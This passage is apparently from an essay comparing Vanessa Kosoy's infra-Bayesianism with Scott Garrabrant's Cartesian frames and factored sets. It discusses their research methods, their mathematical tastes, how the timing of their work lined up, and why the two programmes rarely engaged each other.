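Kosoy described her method to Filan in nearly the opposite way. She starts with an informal problem, such as what kind of AI design could have a safety guarantee, and makes the strongest simplifying assumptions that don't make it trivial. If she can prove something that takes real work, she considers it progress and starts removing the assumptions. If the mathematics gives conclusions that make no sense for the original problem, she revises the model.

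By this standard, a shared language is useful only if it leads to theorems about how well agents perform. Kosoy has also written that she has a "concrete pathway" to a theory of rational agents, which would give her less reason to look for parts of one elsewhere.

The two lines of research differ in emphasis. Garrabrant proved many theorems about Cartesian frames. When a critic complained that infra-Bayesianism had produced few results of interest to outsiders, Kosoy replied that she was comfortable with a research programme that goes without them for a long time. She also granted that infra-Bayesian physicalism had so far produced some theorems but no major results.

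Their mathematical tastes also differ. Garrabrant has a doctorate in combinatorics, the study of finite structures and how to count them. He told Filan that he didn't plan to work with probability very much, and that factored sets were partly meant to extract the combinatorial side of independence so that he could avoid probability. Infra-Bayesianism starts from sets of probability distributions and relies on geometry and topology. *Countably Factored Spaces* draws a similar contrast between a combinatorialist, who sees a set sorted into groups, and a topologist, who sees a new space whose points are the groups.

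These differences would slow collaboration, but they could be overcome, since Appel worked in both lines of research. Some translations are also short, such as the one between ensurable sets and worst-case values.

### Timing and working alone

Garrabrant was never developing frames while Kosoy was developing physicalism. Garrabrant published his last post in the original sequence on frames in November 2020 and had announced factored sets by May 2021. Physicalism didn't appear until late 2021, and Kosoy then spent most of the following year on regret bounds for agents with a boundary.

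Garrabrant moved on because he was dissatisfied with what Cartesian frames took for granted, a reason unrelated to Kosoy. The idea that timing explains why the two lines of research rarely engaged each other is an inference, but it fits the dates well and requires no assumptions about what either researcher thought of the other's work.

This doesn't explain why Kosoy and Appel didn't cite frames as another response to the fixed boundary, since frames had been public for about a year when they published physicalism. But they mostly compare physicalism with AIXI and say little about other attempts to go beyond it. They don't discuss Orseau and Ring's attempt either, although Kosoy knew of it, so we shouldn't read much into the absence of frames.

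By June 2021, Garrabrant had also spent a year thinking mostly by himself. When Filan asked him that month what helped his research, he said isolation had been "pretty good actually". He felt he had previously made the mistake of averaging his views about what to work on with those of the people around him. This is the closest either researcher comes to explaining the lack of engagement, but he was talking about people in general, not Kosoy in particular. He was also not completely isolated, since the first post on frames thanks twelve people by name for helpful conversations.

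A shared institution didn't change this. Garrabrant told Filan that even people at MIRI who think alike don't necessarily work closely together.

### The difficulty of infra-Bayesianism

Many readers found infra-Bayesianism hard to approach. One commented on the physicalism paper that newcomers immediately meet "a giant wall of math that you have no intuition for". This reader was interested in the problem, but found even ordinary Bayesian reasoning intuitive only because of long exposure to simple examples. Another asked for a nearly math-free explanation of why the theory matters. A third kept forgetting what the symbols meant and asked Kosoy to explain the monotonicity principle without symbols, and she did.

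Infra-Bayesian physicalism is harder to learn than Cartesian frames. A small Cartesian frame fits in a table, whereas the physicalism paper has a glossary of more than twenty symbols and assumes some familiarity with earlier work on infra-Bayesianism. Filan told Kosoy that many people seemed to be putting off reading her posts because they looked "a bit mathy" and it wasn't clear what one would get out of them. Another forum user thought infra-Bayesianism had received very little discussion because few people could evaluate it, although those who did discuss it seemed impressed.

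Some readers also found frames hard. Ben Pace, who reviewed the first post a year later, didn't understand the idea at all the first few times he read the mathematics, and it became clear to him only after he saw some examples. Readers who preferred a summary could find one in the *Alignment Newsletter*, where Shah devoted a whole issue to frames.

Difficulty probably explains much of why the two theories weren't discussed more widely and why few third parties compared them. It explains less well why their authors rarely engaged each other. Garrabrant is a mathematician, and Demski, his co-author, could discuss infra-Bayesianism with Kosoy in detail. For Garrabrant, the obstacle would have been the time needed to learn a large theory that didn't address the question he was working on.

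### Developments up to 2026

Researchers have continued to work on infra-Bayesianism and on factored sets, but the two subjects have moved further apart. In 2026, Kosoy and her co-authors were still publishing regret bounds for agents with a boundary, while physicalism has developed more slowly. Research on factored sets has turned to probability and causation, and Garrabrant seems to have published no new theorems about frames since 2021.
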